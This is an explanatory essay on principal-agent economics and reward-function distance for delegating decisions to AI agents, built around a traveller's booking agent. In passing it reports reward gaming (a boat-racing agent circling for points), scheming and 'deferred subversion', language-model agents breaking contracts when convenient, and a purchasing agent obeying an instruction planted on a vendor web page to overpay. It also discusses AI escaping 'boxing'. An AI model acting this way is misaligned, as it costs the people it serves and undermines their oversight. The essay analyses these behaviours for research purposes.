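# Distance between reward functions when decisions are delegated to AI

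## Delegating to an AI as a game between a principal and an agent

People and organisations delegate decisions to AI systems, such as which flight to book, which supplier to order from, or which applicants to interview. Economists have long studied the same arrangement between humans as the principal-agent problem, in which an agent makes decisions on behalf of a principal. Difficulties arise when the agent pursues something other than what the principal values. Researchers who apply the problem to AI usually describe what each party pursues as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or step. They can then ask how far apart the two functions are, and whether that distance indicates how much the principal stands to lose.

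### A traveller and her booking agent

Suppose a traveller lets an AI agent book her trips. She values comfort, but the agent minimises price. Three flights are on sale (the numbers are invented).

| Flight | Price | Traveller's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | €420 | 9 | −420 |
| One stop | €310 | 7 | −310 |
| Two stops, overnight | €240 | 1 | −240 |

The agent books the overnight flight. The traveller gets 1 where she could have had 9, so her regret is 8. Regret always uses the principal's own reward function; by the agent's function the booking was perfect. (For one-shot choices like this, economists usually say "utility function" and mean the same thing.)

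The situation becomes a game once the traveller can move before the agent does. She can delegate or book for herself, which takes an evening she values at 4 points and leaves her with 9 − 4 = 5. She reasons backwards that the agent would take the overnight flight, which is worth only 1 to her, so she books for herself. If the overnight flight sells out, the agent will take the one-stop flight, which is worth 7 to her, so she does better by delegating. Both reward functions are the same in the two cases, so predicting her loss also requires knowing which flights are available.

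Real bookings take several steps, and the standard model for decisions in sequence is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (what the agent has booked so far, today's fares, the days left), a set of actions (book, wait, ask the traveller), the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for what to do in each state, for example "wait while the cheapest fare is above €250 and more than ten days remain, then book it". Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum:

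$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Fares move at random, so the return does too, and one judges a policy by its expected return, $J_R(\pi)$. If $R$ is the principal's reward function and $\pi_A$ is the agent's policy, then her regret against the best available policy is

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_A).$$

The agent, meanwhile, maximises expected return under a different function, the proxy reward, which stands in for what the principal values.

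### What delegation costs

Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave the classic account of such losses in *Theory of the Firm*, with managers running companies that other people own in mind. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage another to perform a service that involves some decision-making authority. They argue that if both sides maximise their own utility, there is good reason to expect the agent to stray from the principal's interests. The resulting agency costs have three components. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and controlling the agent, including through budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guaranteeing good conduct or ensuring that the principal is compensated for bad conduct. Residual loss is the money value of the harm that remains once both parties have monitored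 and bonded as much as is worthwhile.

The traveller might monitor by spending ten minutes checking each itinerary, or by ruling out overnight layovers. A human travel agent who puts up money for a refund guarantee is bonding. If the traveller still spends a bad night on an airport bench despite these measures, that is residual loss.

She should care about the sum of these, since she could get rid of nearly all the residual loss by checking everything, and then she might as well do the booking. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, turn this trade-off into a formula for AI agents. Let $a$ be the share of actions that nobody reviews, $c$ the cost of reviewing one action, $h$ the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and $\beta$ the strength with which errors spread through later unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action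 is

$$T(a) = c(1-a) + ha(1+\beta a),$$

which is lowest at $a^* = (c-h)/(2\beta h)$ whenever that value lies between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1.5$ and a harm of 0.3 times the review cost, the principal should leave about 78% of actions unreviewed. At 0.8 times the review cost the figure drops to about 8%, and once harm exceeds the cost of review she should review everything. Darapaneni and colleagues present this as a conceptual model and concede that nobody has estimated its parameters. The hard one is $h$. It is close kin to regret, and a principal who could read it off the distance between two reward functions would know where to set $a$.

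### How an agent without wants can still diverge

Jensen and Meckling's manager has his own tastes, such as for leisure or a bigger office, whereas a booking program has no such tastes and its designer chooses its goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, accept that the designer and the AI therefore share a goal in principle. But the AI's behaviour follows the stated reward, which may differ from the intended one. Their example is a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a learning system with the game's points. The system learned to score highly by circling around the targets, and it never finished the race.

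That is enough to create a conflict of interest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" when it does well by its own reward function even where this lowers value for the human, and they reserve "strongly strategic" for hypothetical systems that would rewrite their rewards or manipulate people. A weakly strategic system does not need to plot against anyone. However, Darapaneni and colleagues point out that incentive pay, the usual remedy for a wayward manager, does not work on an agent without interests. The remaining remedies are monitoring and constraints that developers build into the agent, and they treat these constraints as the counterpart of bonding.

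Researchers differ on whether current AI agents have hidden goals. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) holds that most arguably do not, but expects this to change once agents act for many users and organisations with unknown objectives. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites evidence of scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, as a sign that training itself can produce goal conflicts. The formal game needs only the function that the agent's behaviour maximises, wherever it came from. But the origin matters a good deal when measuring the distance between the principal's and the agent's reward functions, because one can read a written proxy, whereas a goal that emerged in training has to be inferred from behaviour or from the system's internals.

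### The reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's central claim, which they support by comparison with contracts, is that a bad reward function is the normal case rather than a drafting error. What economists call a complete contingent contract would align the agent perfectly by specifying its reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists and lawyers accepted decades ago that such contracts are routinely impossible to write. The parties cannot foresee everything, covering what they do foresee takes effort, and courts cannot verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more.

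Reward design runs into the same obstacles. The booking agent's designers did not think of airport strikes, and they decided that a special rule for travellers with infants was not worth the engineering time. No known technique could turn "a pleasant hotel" into a signal the system could learn from. They left some other requirements for the next version. Misspecification is in this sense "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and the sensible aim is the best incomplete reward rather than a complete one.

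In contract theory, Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when only some parts of a job are measurable, stronger incentives on those parts can pull effort away from the rest. For example, paying teachers by test scores can lead them to teach to the test, so a flat salary may be better. The same problem arises if the booking agent has an exact signal for price and a vague one for comfort. The traveller may then be better off if the agent's designer deliberately weakens the price signal. Making one component of a proxy more accurate can thus increase the principal's loss.

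Human contracts are also incomplete, but most of them work anyway. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with a thought experiment borrowed from Amodei and colleagues. A robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function has no term for vases. A person paid per box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases, would walk around it. Courts and custom add implied terms to her contract, so if she broke the vase she might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad name, or feel ashamed. Both parties know this when they sign, which is why they can accept an incomplete contract.

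A designer also cannot simply add the missing norm as another term in the reward. A rule such as "disturb as little as possible" fails if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, because the vase then no longer matters. The worker can predict what her community would condemn in the case at hand, and she is disposed to count that condemnation against an action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that robust alignment will require building both this ability and this disposition into AI.

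Language models have since made the predicting half of the conjecture look easier, because they can work from rules and requests in ordinary prose. Alignment researchers have also begun to borrow from legal practice, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes. But prose also leaves gaps. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models differ in how they read the same rules by default, though they usually read them broadly, and that AI developers have neglected the methods courts use to keep interpretation consistent. In the tests of *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated and carried out contracts in plain language. They left out contingencies that they could have expressed, obtained less value than a simple rule of gradual concession, and broke contracts when it was convenient.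 These breaches bear on the other half of the conjecture, because an agent may understand an obligation and still give it too little weight.

### Goals, information and competence

The traveller's regret of 8 on the overnight flight would be the same whether it came from a difference in goals, information or competence. The agent may have chosen that flight because its goal is to minimise price. It may instead have the same reward function as the traveller, but have relied on an outdated listing that described the overnight flight as direct. Or it may have had the same function and accurate listings, but searched so poorly that it never found the other two flights.

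A distance between reward functions measures only the difference in goals, so it is zero in the other two cases even though the regret is still 8. The distance can also be positive when the regret is zero. If the direct flight were the cheapest, an agent that minimises price would book exactly what she wants, despite having a different goal.

Either the agent or the principal can lack information. The outdated listing misled the agent. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a worse case, in which a purchasing agent reads a vendor's web page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. When the principal lacks information, economists speak of adverse selection if she cannot tell before delegating what type of agent she faces, and of moral hazard if she cannot observe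 what it does afterwards, as when the traveller sees the ticket but not the agent's search.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, stresses that information gaps can cause failure even when the objective is perfect. He argues that conflicting goals between humans are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem, since a fully informed principal could in theory write a contract that gets the agent to act as the principal wants. With AI, a misspecified objective can be enough to cause the problem by itself.

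In practice, the categories of goals, information and competence overlap. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces the loss from AI agents to misspecification, incomplete context, stale memory, conflicting policies and faulty translation of the principal's mandate. Misspecification clearly belongs with goals, and stale memory with information, but faulty translation could go under goals or competence. An agent that has never learned that the traveller hates layovers lacks information, yet it also acts on a reward function that differs from hers. It seems cleanest to count ignorance of her tastes under goals and ignorance of the world under information, because comparing reward functions reveals only the former.

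An agent's competence can also be a reason to delegate to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a somewhat misaligned but highly capable agent may merit delegation if its reach gives access to better decision problems than the principal would face alone. A booking agent with access to fares the traveller could never find might serve her better than she could serve herself, even if it gives price too much weight. So even a well-measured gap between the principal's and agent's goals is only one input to the decision to delegate.

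### Whose reward function?

The discussion so far assumes a single principal. On a business trip, however, the employer pays and the traveller takes the flight, and they may rank the three flights in opposite orders. LaCroix distinguishes those who build, deploy, profit from or use a system from those it affects, and argues that a system can be well aligned relative to one principal and badly misaligned relative to another. His main case is predictive policing, where people in over-policed neighbourhoods bear the consequences of the model's errors and are the least able to get them corrected. He concludes that, for sufficiently complex systems, it is incoherent to talk about alignment without saying whom the system is aligned with.

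A two-player model leaves out the people who never got to be the principal, and it doesn't explain how the principal came to hold that position. It also hides the interests of the company that collects the agent's fee, though the program itself may have no wants of its own. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) considers agents that charge by the token, the small unit of text providers use to measure language model usage. Charging this way rewards long-winded answers and needless deliberation, and it leaves room for secretly substituting a cheaper model.

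I don't think this sinks the two-player model.

One can calculate the distance separately for each principal, first between the agent's reward function and the employer's, then between the agent's and the traveller's. The two distances will differ, as LaCroix would predict, and comparing them does not show whose should count. Jensen and Meckling's definition already allowed the principal to be "one or more persons", and there is a separate theory of games with several principals.

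LaCroix's other objection is that measuring how far a proxy lies from the true objective requires formalising the true objective, and anyone who could do that would use it to write a better proxy. He therefore holds that, for complex objectives, measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle. This seems too strong as a general claim. The traveller could look through a hundred past bookings and mark the thirty where she would have chosen differently, without being able to write down the rule behind her choices. She would then have evidence of a gap, and some idea of its size, before she knew how to close it. LaCroix could fairly reply that her hundred verdicts are themselves a proxy, and may be a poor guide to what she would choose on an unfamiliar trip. How far such partial measurements can be trusted is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one.

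The simplest economic models assume that the gap between the principal's goals and the agent's is a single known number, the bias, which is the distance between the actions they each like best. Reward functions over many states and actions have no such built-in number, so someone has to define a distance between them. A principal deciding whether to delegate therefore needs to know whether the gap can be given a number at all, and whether that number predicts her loss.

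## Economic models in which divergence is a single number

Bengt Holmström began the economic study of delegation to a biased agent around 1980, and Melumad and Shibano (1991) and Alonso and Matouschek (2008) extended it. In the simplest version, the agent's bias and the principal's uncertainty determine the principal's loss under each way of dividing the decision between them.

### Four ways to make one decision

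Suppose the traveller's trip needs a connection, and someone has to choose the length of the layover. The right length depends on how often the incoming flight runs late, and only the agent has the delay records. On a scale where 0 means one hour and 1 means five hours, let the state $t$ be the layover that would suit her best. The agent knows $t$, while she considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the booking leaves a layover of $a$, she loses $(a-t)^2$ and the agent loses $(a-t-b)^2$, with no payments between them. The agent therefore prefers a layover of $t+b$. With $b = 0.1$, it wants 24 minutes more than she does, perhaps because its developers penalised missed connections heavily.

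If she decides alone, her best choice is the average state, 1/2, which corresponds to three hours. Her expected loss is then the variance of $t$, $1/12 \approx 0.083$.

She could instead ask the agent for $t$ and then choose for herself. The trouble is that if she took its reports at face value, it would report $t+b$. She would learn to subtract $b$, it would exaggerate further, and exact reports would stop meaning anything. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what survives of such costless, unverifiable advice, which economists call cheap talk. In equilibrium the agent reveals only which of several intervals contains the state. With two intervals, "short" and "long", divided at $t_1$, she responds with their midpoints, $t_1/2$ and $(1+t_1)/2$. An agent that sees exactly $t_1$ must be indifferent between the two, so its favourite action lies halfway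 between them:

$$t_1 + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_1}{2} + \frac{1+t_1}{2}\right), \quad\text{hence}\quad t_1 = \frac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

For $b = 0.1$ the division falls at 0.3, and she books 0.15 after hearing "short" and 0.65 after hearing "long". Her expected loss is $(0.3^3 + 0.7^3)/12 \approx 0.031$, or in general $1/48 + b^2$. By the same reasoning, $N$ intervals require $b < 1/(2N(N-1))$. Three intervals need a bias below 1/12, and once the bias reaches 1/4 the advice is worthless.

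Under full delegation the agent books $t+b$ every time, and she loses $b^2 = 0.010$, a third of what she loses by taking advice. The general formula for her loss with two-interval advice is $b^2 + 1/48$, where the extra 1/48 comes from the detail that the agent withholds.

She can do slightly better by capping the layover at some $c$. The agent then books $c$ whenever the state is above $c-b$, and the best cap equals the average state in that range, $(c-b+1)/2$, which gives $c = 1-b$. For states up to $1-2b$ she still loses $b^2$. Above that she loses $(1-b-t)^2$, so the total is

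$$b^2(1-2b) + \int_{1-2b}^{1}(1-b-t)^2\,dt = b^2 - \frac{4}{3}b^3 \approx 0.0087.$$

| Arrangement | Expected loss | At $b=0.1$ | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She decides alone | $1/12$ | 0.083 | 69 minutes |
| She acts on the agent's advice | $1/48 + b^2$ | 0.031 | 42 minutes |
| Full delegation | $b^2$ | 0.010 | 24 minutes |
| Delegation capped at $1-b$ | $b^2 - \frac{4}{3}b^3$ | 0.0087 | 22 minutes |

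Uncapped delegation beats deciding alone when $b^2 < 1/12$, or when $b$ is below about 0.289, the standard deviation of $t$. The standard deviation is also the threshold for other distributions, because the expected loss from deciding alone is always the variance. A bias of 24 minutes is therefore small where the right layover varies by hours, but she would do better to fix the layover herself at an airport where it hardly varies. With the best cap, the break-even point rises to $b = 0.5$, where the cap is 1/2 and leaves the agent no real choice.

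In a more general setting, Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, similarly found that the principal prefers delegating a decision to making it herself on the agent's advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A likely reason is that an agent who expects refusals proposes what will be approved instead of what it knows to be best. Requiring human approval of each AI action could therefore have a similar drawback if the system was trained on approvals, but not if it doesn't take refusals into account when choosing what to propose.

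The advantage of delegation over advice also depends on having many actions to choose from. If the only question is whether to take the 9 a.m. flight, the agent's advice can only be yes or no, and a traveller who always follows it gets the same result as if she had delegated.

*Noisy talk*, a study of cheap talk with communication errors, finds that with these losses and a uniform state, a small enough amount of noise can raise welfare at almost every level of bias. It also identifies a noise level at which welfare is as high as any communication device could make it. Noise helps, roughly, because the principal reacts less strongly to a message that may be garbled, so the agent gains less by exaggerating.

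### The ally principle and its exceptions

The ally principle is the rule that a principal should give more discretion to agents who share her goals. The capped arrangement is consistent with it. The agent's lowest favourite action is $b$ and the cap is $1-b$, so the agent uses a range of length $1-2b$, which shrinks as the bias grows. The principle fails in several other cases, so a principal cannot always rank agents by bias and set their limits accordingly.

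One exception comes from Dessein, who found that a principal should sometimes hand the decision to an intermediary. Suppose $b = 0.3$ and the traveller can't enforce a cap. She would lose 0.090 by delegating fully, and the agent's advice is worthless at this bias, so she decides alone and loses 0.083. If she instead hands the decision to an uninformed intermediary with a bias of 0.15, who takes advice from the agent, she does better. The intermediary's bias differs from the agent's by only 0.15, so the agent will tell the intermediary whether $t$ lies above or below 0.2. The traveller loses 0.043 because this information is coarse and $0.15^2$ because the intermediary is biased, for a total of 0.066. An intermediary who shared her goals perfectly would learn nothing from the agent and would not reduce her loss. If she could enforce a cap at 0.7, she would lose only 0.054, so the exception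 matters mainly when limits are hard to enforce.

Agents may also need a reason to become informed. Suppose learning $t$ takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.09 for the agent. The traveller can check whether the agent learned $t$, but not what it found. She lets it choose the layover if it did and otherwise books three hours. An agent with no bias loses only 0.083 by staying ignorant, so it doesn't learn $t$. An agent with a bias of 0.1 would lose 0.093, because its preferred layover also differs from three hours on average. It therefore learns $t$, and the traveller's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.010. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent whose reward function penalizes computing time.

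*The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (Augias and Uhe, 2025) shows that a principal should grant more discretion to an agent with better outside options, even if its goals are no closer to hers, because the agent must find the arrangement worth accepting. The result holds for a constant bias and a log-concave distribution of states (a family that includes the uniform distribution and the bell curve). An AI system that cannot refuse work has no outside option in this sense, although the company that supplies it may have one.

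### Delegating without knowing the odds

The numbers so far rely on the traveller's belief that every state is equally likely, but on an unfamiliar route she may have no idea how the states are distributed. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) merges the work of two groups of economists who solved this problem independently in September 2026. Their principal knows the bias and the range of possible states, but not the probabilities. She chooses the rule that minimizes her largest regret across all states, where regret is how much worse off she is than if she could see the state and choose for herself.

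Suppose she has to commit to one fixed delegation set. If the set contains any action $x$ between $b$ and $1+b$, the agent takes it in the state $t = x-b$, where it is exactly what the agent wants, and she loses $b^2$. She can avoid this only by offering a set that leaves the agent no useful choice. The best such set is the single action 1/2, with a worst-case loss of 1/4. Full delegation is therefore optimal up to $b = 1/2$, and beyond that it is optimal not to delegate. The cap that lowered her average loss does not reduce her worst-case loss, since she still loses the full $b^2$ whenever the right layover is short.

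A random rule can do better. For $b = 1/2$, He et al. consider a principal who fixes the action at 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets the agent choose any action from 1/2 to 1. The fixed action does badly in high states and the interval in low ones, so mixing them evens out the losses and lowers her worst expected loss from 1/4 to 3/16.

The best random rule always allows a default action,

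$$a_0 = b\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{1-1/b}\right),$$

and always forbids everything between $a_0$ and $2b - a_0$. Above this gap the agent sometimes gets an interval to choose from, with a floor and ceiling that the principal draws at random. Her worst-case loss is $a_0^2$. For $b = 1/2$, the agent may always book about 2 hours 38 minutes and never anything between that and 3 hours 22 minutes. The gap is there because even in the lowest state the agent would like a longer layover than the default, and it would drift upwards if slightly longer ones were on offer.

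Randomness also discourages exaggeration, because under squared losses both parties dislike unpredictable outcomes. The rule makes outcomes more variable for higher states, so an agent that acts as if the state were higher than it is gets a longer layover on average, but a less predictable one. Economists compare this to burning money, since the variability hurts both parties and is useful only for its effect on incentives. He and colleagues prove that no other incentive-compatible rule gives a better guarantee.

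How much all this is worth depends heavily on the bias, as their formulas show when one puts numbers in.

| Bias | Worst-case loss, best fixed rule | Worst-case loss, best random rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0815 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.1665 |
| 0.8 | 0.2500 | 0.2386 |

At $b = 0.1$ the gain is about one part in eight thousand, so a principal with a closely aligned agent can delegate without using lotteries. At $b = 0.5$ the random rule removes a third of the loss.

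In practice, the principal can announce a randomly drawn floor instead of drawing a whole set at once. The agent then either keeps the default or applies for more. A lottery decides whether the application succeeds, and if it does, the agent chooses freely within the interval. Researchers have compared this to company investment, where managers must clear a hurdle before headquarters releases a large budget. A software permission system could run such a lottery more reliably than a manager, who would be tempted to redraw when the result seemed unreasonable. The rule remains optimal when the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias.

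*Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026), one of the two papers behind the merger, allows the bias to change with the state. If disagreement is small in low states and grows in higher ones, the principal should give the agent its preferred action in low states, use lotteries in middle states, and apply one common lottery to all high states. The two parties may also agree in one state and disagree on either side of it. An agent that overreacts, wanting very short layovers at quiet airports and very long ones at busy airports, should get its preferred action near the point of agreement and face lotteries further out. For a timid agent, which always wants to stay near the middle, the principal should do the opposite. She should add randomness even where the two agree completely, because a guaranteed middle option would tempt the agent in states where she wants a bolder response.

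McGovern and colleagues also ask whether a principal who delegates many decisions should link them, for instance through an overall budget. Earlier work found that linking can help when the states are independent and she knows their distribution. But she gains nothing from linking if she doesn't know how the states are related and preferences are separable and suitably similar across decisions. In the worst case all the states move together, so restraint on one decision cannot offset indulgence on another.

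These are guarantees against the worst state, but most principals know something about the state. He and colleagues point out that if a principal knows only the average state, the best rule is again an interval or a lottery over intervals.

### Paying the agent

The delegation models assume that the principal cannot pay the agent. Contract theory covers the case where she can, which gives her a remedy besides limiting the agent's choices. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) extends contract theory to agents that learn by trial and error from rewards.

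Their starting point is a single task in which the principal sees the outcome but not the agent's action. She offers a contract that promises a payment $w(o)$ for each outcome $o$. Payments can't be negative, a condition called limited liability. In one of their examples, the agent can make an effort that costs it 0.8 and produces a good outcome 90% of the time, or do nothing and produce one 10% of the time. A good outcome is worth 14/9 to the principal. Taking a single round of this example, a payment of $w$ for the good outcome makes effort worthwhile if

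$$0.9w - 0.8 \geq 0.1w,$$

so she has to offer 1. Her expected gain is $0.9 \times (14/9 - 1) = 0.5$, compared with 0.16 if she pays nothing. The agent ends up 0.1 better off than it would be without a contract. This surplus is an agency rent. If she could observe the effort she would pay exactly 0.8 for it and keep 0.6.

In the full model, Ivanov and colleagues put a problem like this into every state of a Markov decision process. At each step the principal sees the state and offers a contract, the agent acts, and the outcome determines the payment and influences the next state. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each party's policy is optimal from every state onwards, so the principal cannot rely on threats she would not later want to carry out.

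The algorithm starts from an arbitrary payment policy, such as paying nothing. It computes the agent's best policy in response, then the principal's best payments given how the agent responds, and repeats. With a horizon of $T$ steps, it reaches equilibrium in at most $T+1$ rounds. The last step is solved first, since nothing follows it, and each further round solves the step before. When the environment is unknown, both parties use Q-learning to estimate long-run value. The principal learns which action to recommend in each state, and a linear programme finds the cheapest payments that make the agent prefer that action.

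An estimation error that puts a payment slightly below the threshold can change the agent's choice. Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained the principal with approximate methods and tested its payments on an agent that responded perfectly. On randomly generated decision trees, the principal came within 1–2% of the optimum, although it recommended the best action in only about 90% of states. For cases where errors do more damage, they propose "nudging", which means adding small extra payments to keep the agent from deviating.

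A harder test used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. A player earns 1 for a coin of their own colour and 0.2 for any other coin. Total reward is therefore highest when each player leaves the other's coins alone, but self-interested learners take them. A benevolent principal learned to induce near-optimal cooperation with payments of just above 30% of total welfare. Agents trained from scratch with these payments followed the principal's recommendations in 80–90% of states. A simpler scheme that paid out a constant share of welfare, with the same budget, did much worse because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others. On a smaller grid, the method needed a form of nudging to perform well.

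The payments enter the reward these agents learn from, so Darapaneni and colleagues' objection that incentive pay means nothing to an agent without interests does not apply. Ivanov and colleagues have in mind agents that belong to other people, whose training the principal does not control, so she can add to their reward but not rewrite it. Even so, computing the smallest payments that work requires the agent's own value estimates during training. The principal has to know the conflict of interest before she can set the payments, just as she has to know the bias in the delegation models.

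### The dispute over AI risk

Researchers disagree about how far these models apply to AI. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats principal-agent economics and the law of agency as robust frameworks for addressing many of the problems AI agents pose. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* adds that economists had already defined some of what AI researchers now describe under new names, such as "deferred subversion" by a scheming agent. An older dispute was about whether the economics is a reason to worry less about AI.

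The economist Robin Hanson started this debate with a blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, which responded to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems optimise measurable proxies until those no longer match what people want, and in which some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Hanson read this as a claim that agency losses would explode as agents became more capable. He argued that the economic literature does not support that claim. According to Hanson, economists find that agency gets harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when outcomes are noisier or when agents can coordinate more easily, but not when agents are smarter. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents, and they typically predict modest losses. He gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old who must hire people to manage a fortune,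 and doubted that abler managers would leave the child worse off.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, consulted several economists and concluded that the literature provides little evidence in either direction. Christiano told them he did not expect unusual agency rents, but worried that AI systems would collect ordinary rents, use them to grow powerful, and later compete or fight with humans. That harm would happen outside the delegated task, so agency models do not measure it.

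Carlier and Davidson also point out that nearly all agency models give the principal a complete list of the agent's actions, while scenarios in which an AI system pursues a badly specified goal to disaster depend on an action she never thought of. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model in which a principal rewards lower carbon emissions without knowing that some chemical reaction would achieve them and kill everyone. Economists have had little reason to publish such a model because its conclusion follows so directly from its assumption. The absence of such models from the literature is therefore only weak evidence that this kind of disaster can't happen.

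Carlier and Davidson add five general difficulties, in descending order of seriousness. First, economists rarely model a principal who is less capable than the agent, and Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning is more limited than the agent's. Second, small changes in assumptions can change the results. Third, agency rents leave out other harms. Fourth, most models assume that courts will enforce contracts. Fifth, most assume that agents work for pay, though this concerns Carlier and Davidson little because computing power or some other resource could play the same role.

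Some of the replies raise good objections. One reader argued that agency relationships between humans must also involve plenty of unforeseen actions, so anyone who thinks these matter especially for AI should build a model that shows it. Carlier and Davidson answered that the economists they had asked expected to learn little from such models. The reader countered that supply and demand models are useful even though their conclusions follow just as directly from their assumptions. Another reader noted that Carlier and Davidson had not described how they searched the literature, which matters because their argument rests on not finding relevant papers. A third suggested that the relevant "contract" with an AI is the motivation its designers build in, which needs no court to enforce it.

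The commenter Wei Dai asked why imperfect monitoring should produce rents at all, since a principal who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer could reduce the agent's gain to zero. Carlier and Davidson softened their claim that agents "will" get rents to say that they "could". In the single-round contract above, the agent keeps 0.1 because the principal cannot fine it. If she could charge it 0.1 after a bad outcome, she would need to pay only 0.9 after a good one, and the rent would disappear. Whether AI agents earn rents would then depend partly on whether they or their owners have anything to forfeit.

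Carlier and Davidson are also sceptical of the delegation models. They equate a delegation set with "boxing" an AI, or confining it to approved actions, and object that economists simply assume the AI cannot escape this confinement. The objection is serious for a system that can get around its restrictions, but the assumption is reasonable for a booking agent whose payment card has a spending limit. A delegation set also has the advantage of excluding actions nobody foresaw, because it permits only those it lists. The traveller still needs to know what the permitted actions can lead to.

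### What the bias leaves out

A single number describes AI agents less well than it describes the agents in these economic models. The number, called the bias, is the difference between the two parties' favourite actions, and it ignores how each party ranks the rest. That is enough in models with squared losses, where an agent's favourite action determines its whole ranking, but an AI agent's reward function need not have this form.

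Suppose the traveller's agent may book a layover of only 0.4 or 0.6. The right layover is $t = 0.35$ and the agent's bias is 0.1, so it prefers 0.45. With squared losses it books 0.4, the closer option, and the traveller loses 0.0025. A second agent also prefers 0.45, but it counts being too short ten times as heavily as being too long. It rates 0.4 at a loss of $10 \times 0.05^2 = 0.025$ and 0.6 at $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, so it books 0.6. The traveller then loses 0.0625, which is 25 times as much for the same bias. Both agents would book 0.45 under full delegation, so she can't tell them apart until she restricts their choices, as the theory recommends.

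The agent in the model also knows the state perfectly. If its estimate of $t$ instead has an error variance of $v$, the principal's expected loss from delegating is $b^2 + v$, so delegating to an unbiased agent with no information is as bad as deciding alone. She can observe neither term directly. Economists usually take $b$ as given, which is reasonable for a manager with a known taste for large projects. With an AI agent, she would have to estimate $b$ before setting any cap. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models exaggerate as the cheap-talk model predicts.

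Multiplying the agent's losses by 100 doesn't change its favourite action, so the bias $b$ stays the same. This is an advantage of the measure, because the agent behaves no differently. Subtracting one reward function from the other, outcome by outcome, would give a much larger gap after the multiplication, even though the traveller would get the same layover.

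## How the distance between two reward functions is measured

Subtraction exaggerates the gap between two reward functions that differ only in scale, and it can also understate a real conflict. The usual version is the $L_2$ distance, which squares the difference for each outcome, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The traveller's rewards for her three flights are 9, 7 and 1. If an agent's are 90, 70 and 10, the distance is about 103, but the agent would still book the flight she wants, because $R$ and $10R$ rank all policies identically. If her rewards were instead 0.009, 0.007 and 0.001, and the agent had the same numbers with minus signs, the distance would be only about 0.02. The agent would book the flight she likes least, because $R$ and $-R$ rank policies in opposite orders.

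Instead of comparing the numerical values of two reward functions, one can train an agent on the proxy and score its behaviour by the true reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method. Training takes a lot of computation, and a low score may mean only that the training failed. A high score can also mislead. Suppose the principal prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent will choose A and score perfectly, but once A becomes unavailable, it will choose C, the principal's least favourite. Checking the proxy on a fixed set of test cases doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent that maximises the proxy ends up in situations the test cases did not cover, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out.

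Researchers have therefore looked for a distance that can be computed directly from two reward functions and is zero when they rank policies alike. Such a distance is a pseudometric. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two functions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Unlike an ordinary metric, it can be zero between functions that assign different rewards, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) recommends pseudometrics for this reason. Such pairs are common because developers now learn many reward functions from data. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that several different functions can explain the same set of expert demonstrations.

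### Changes that leave the ranking of policies intact

The simplest harmless change to a reward function is positive scaling. For example, multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every policy's expected return by 10, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Potential shaping is less obvious. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

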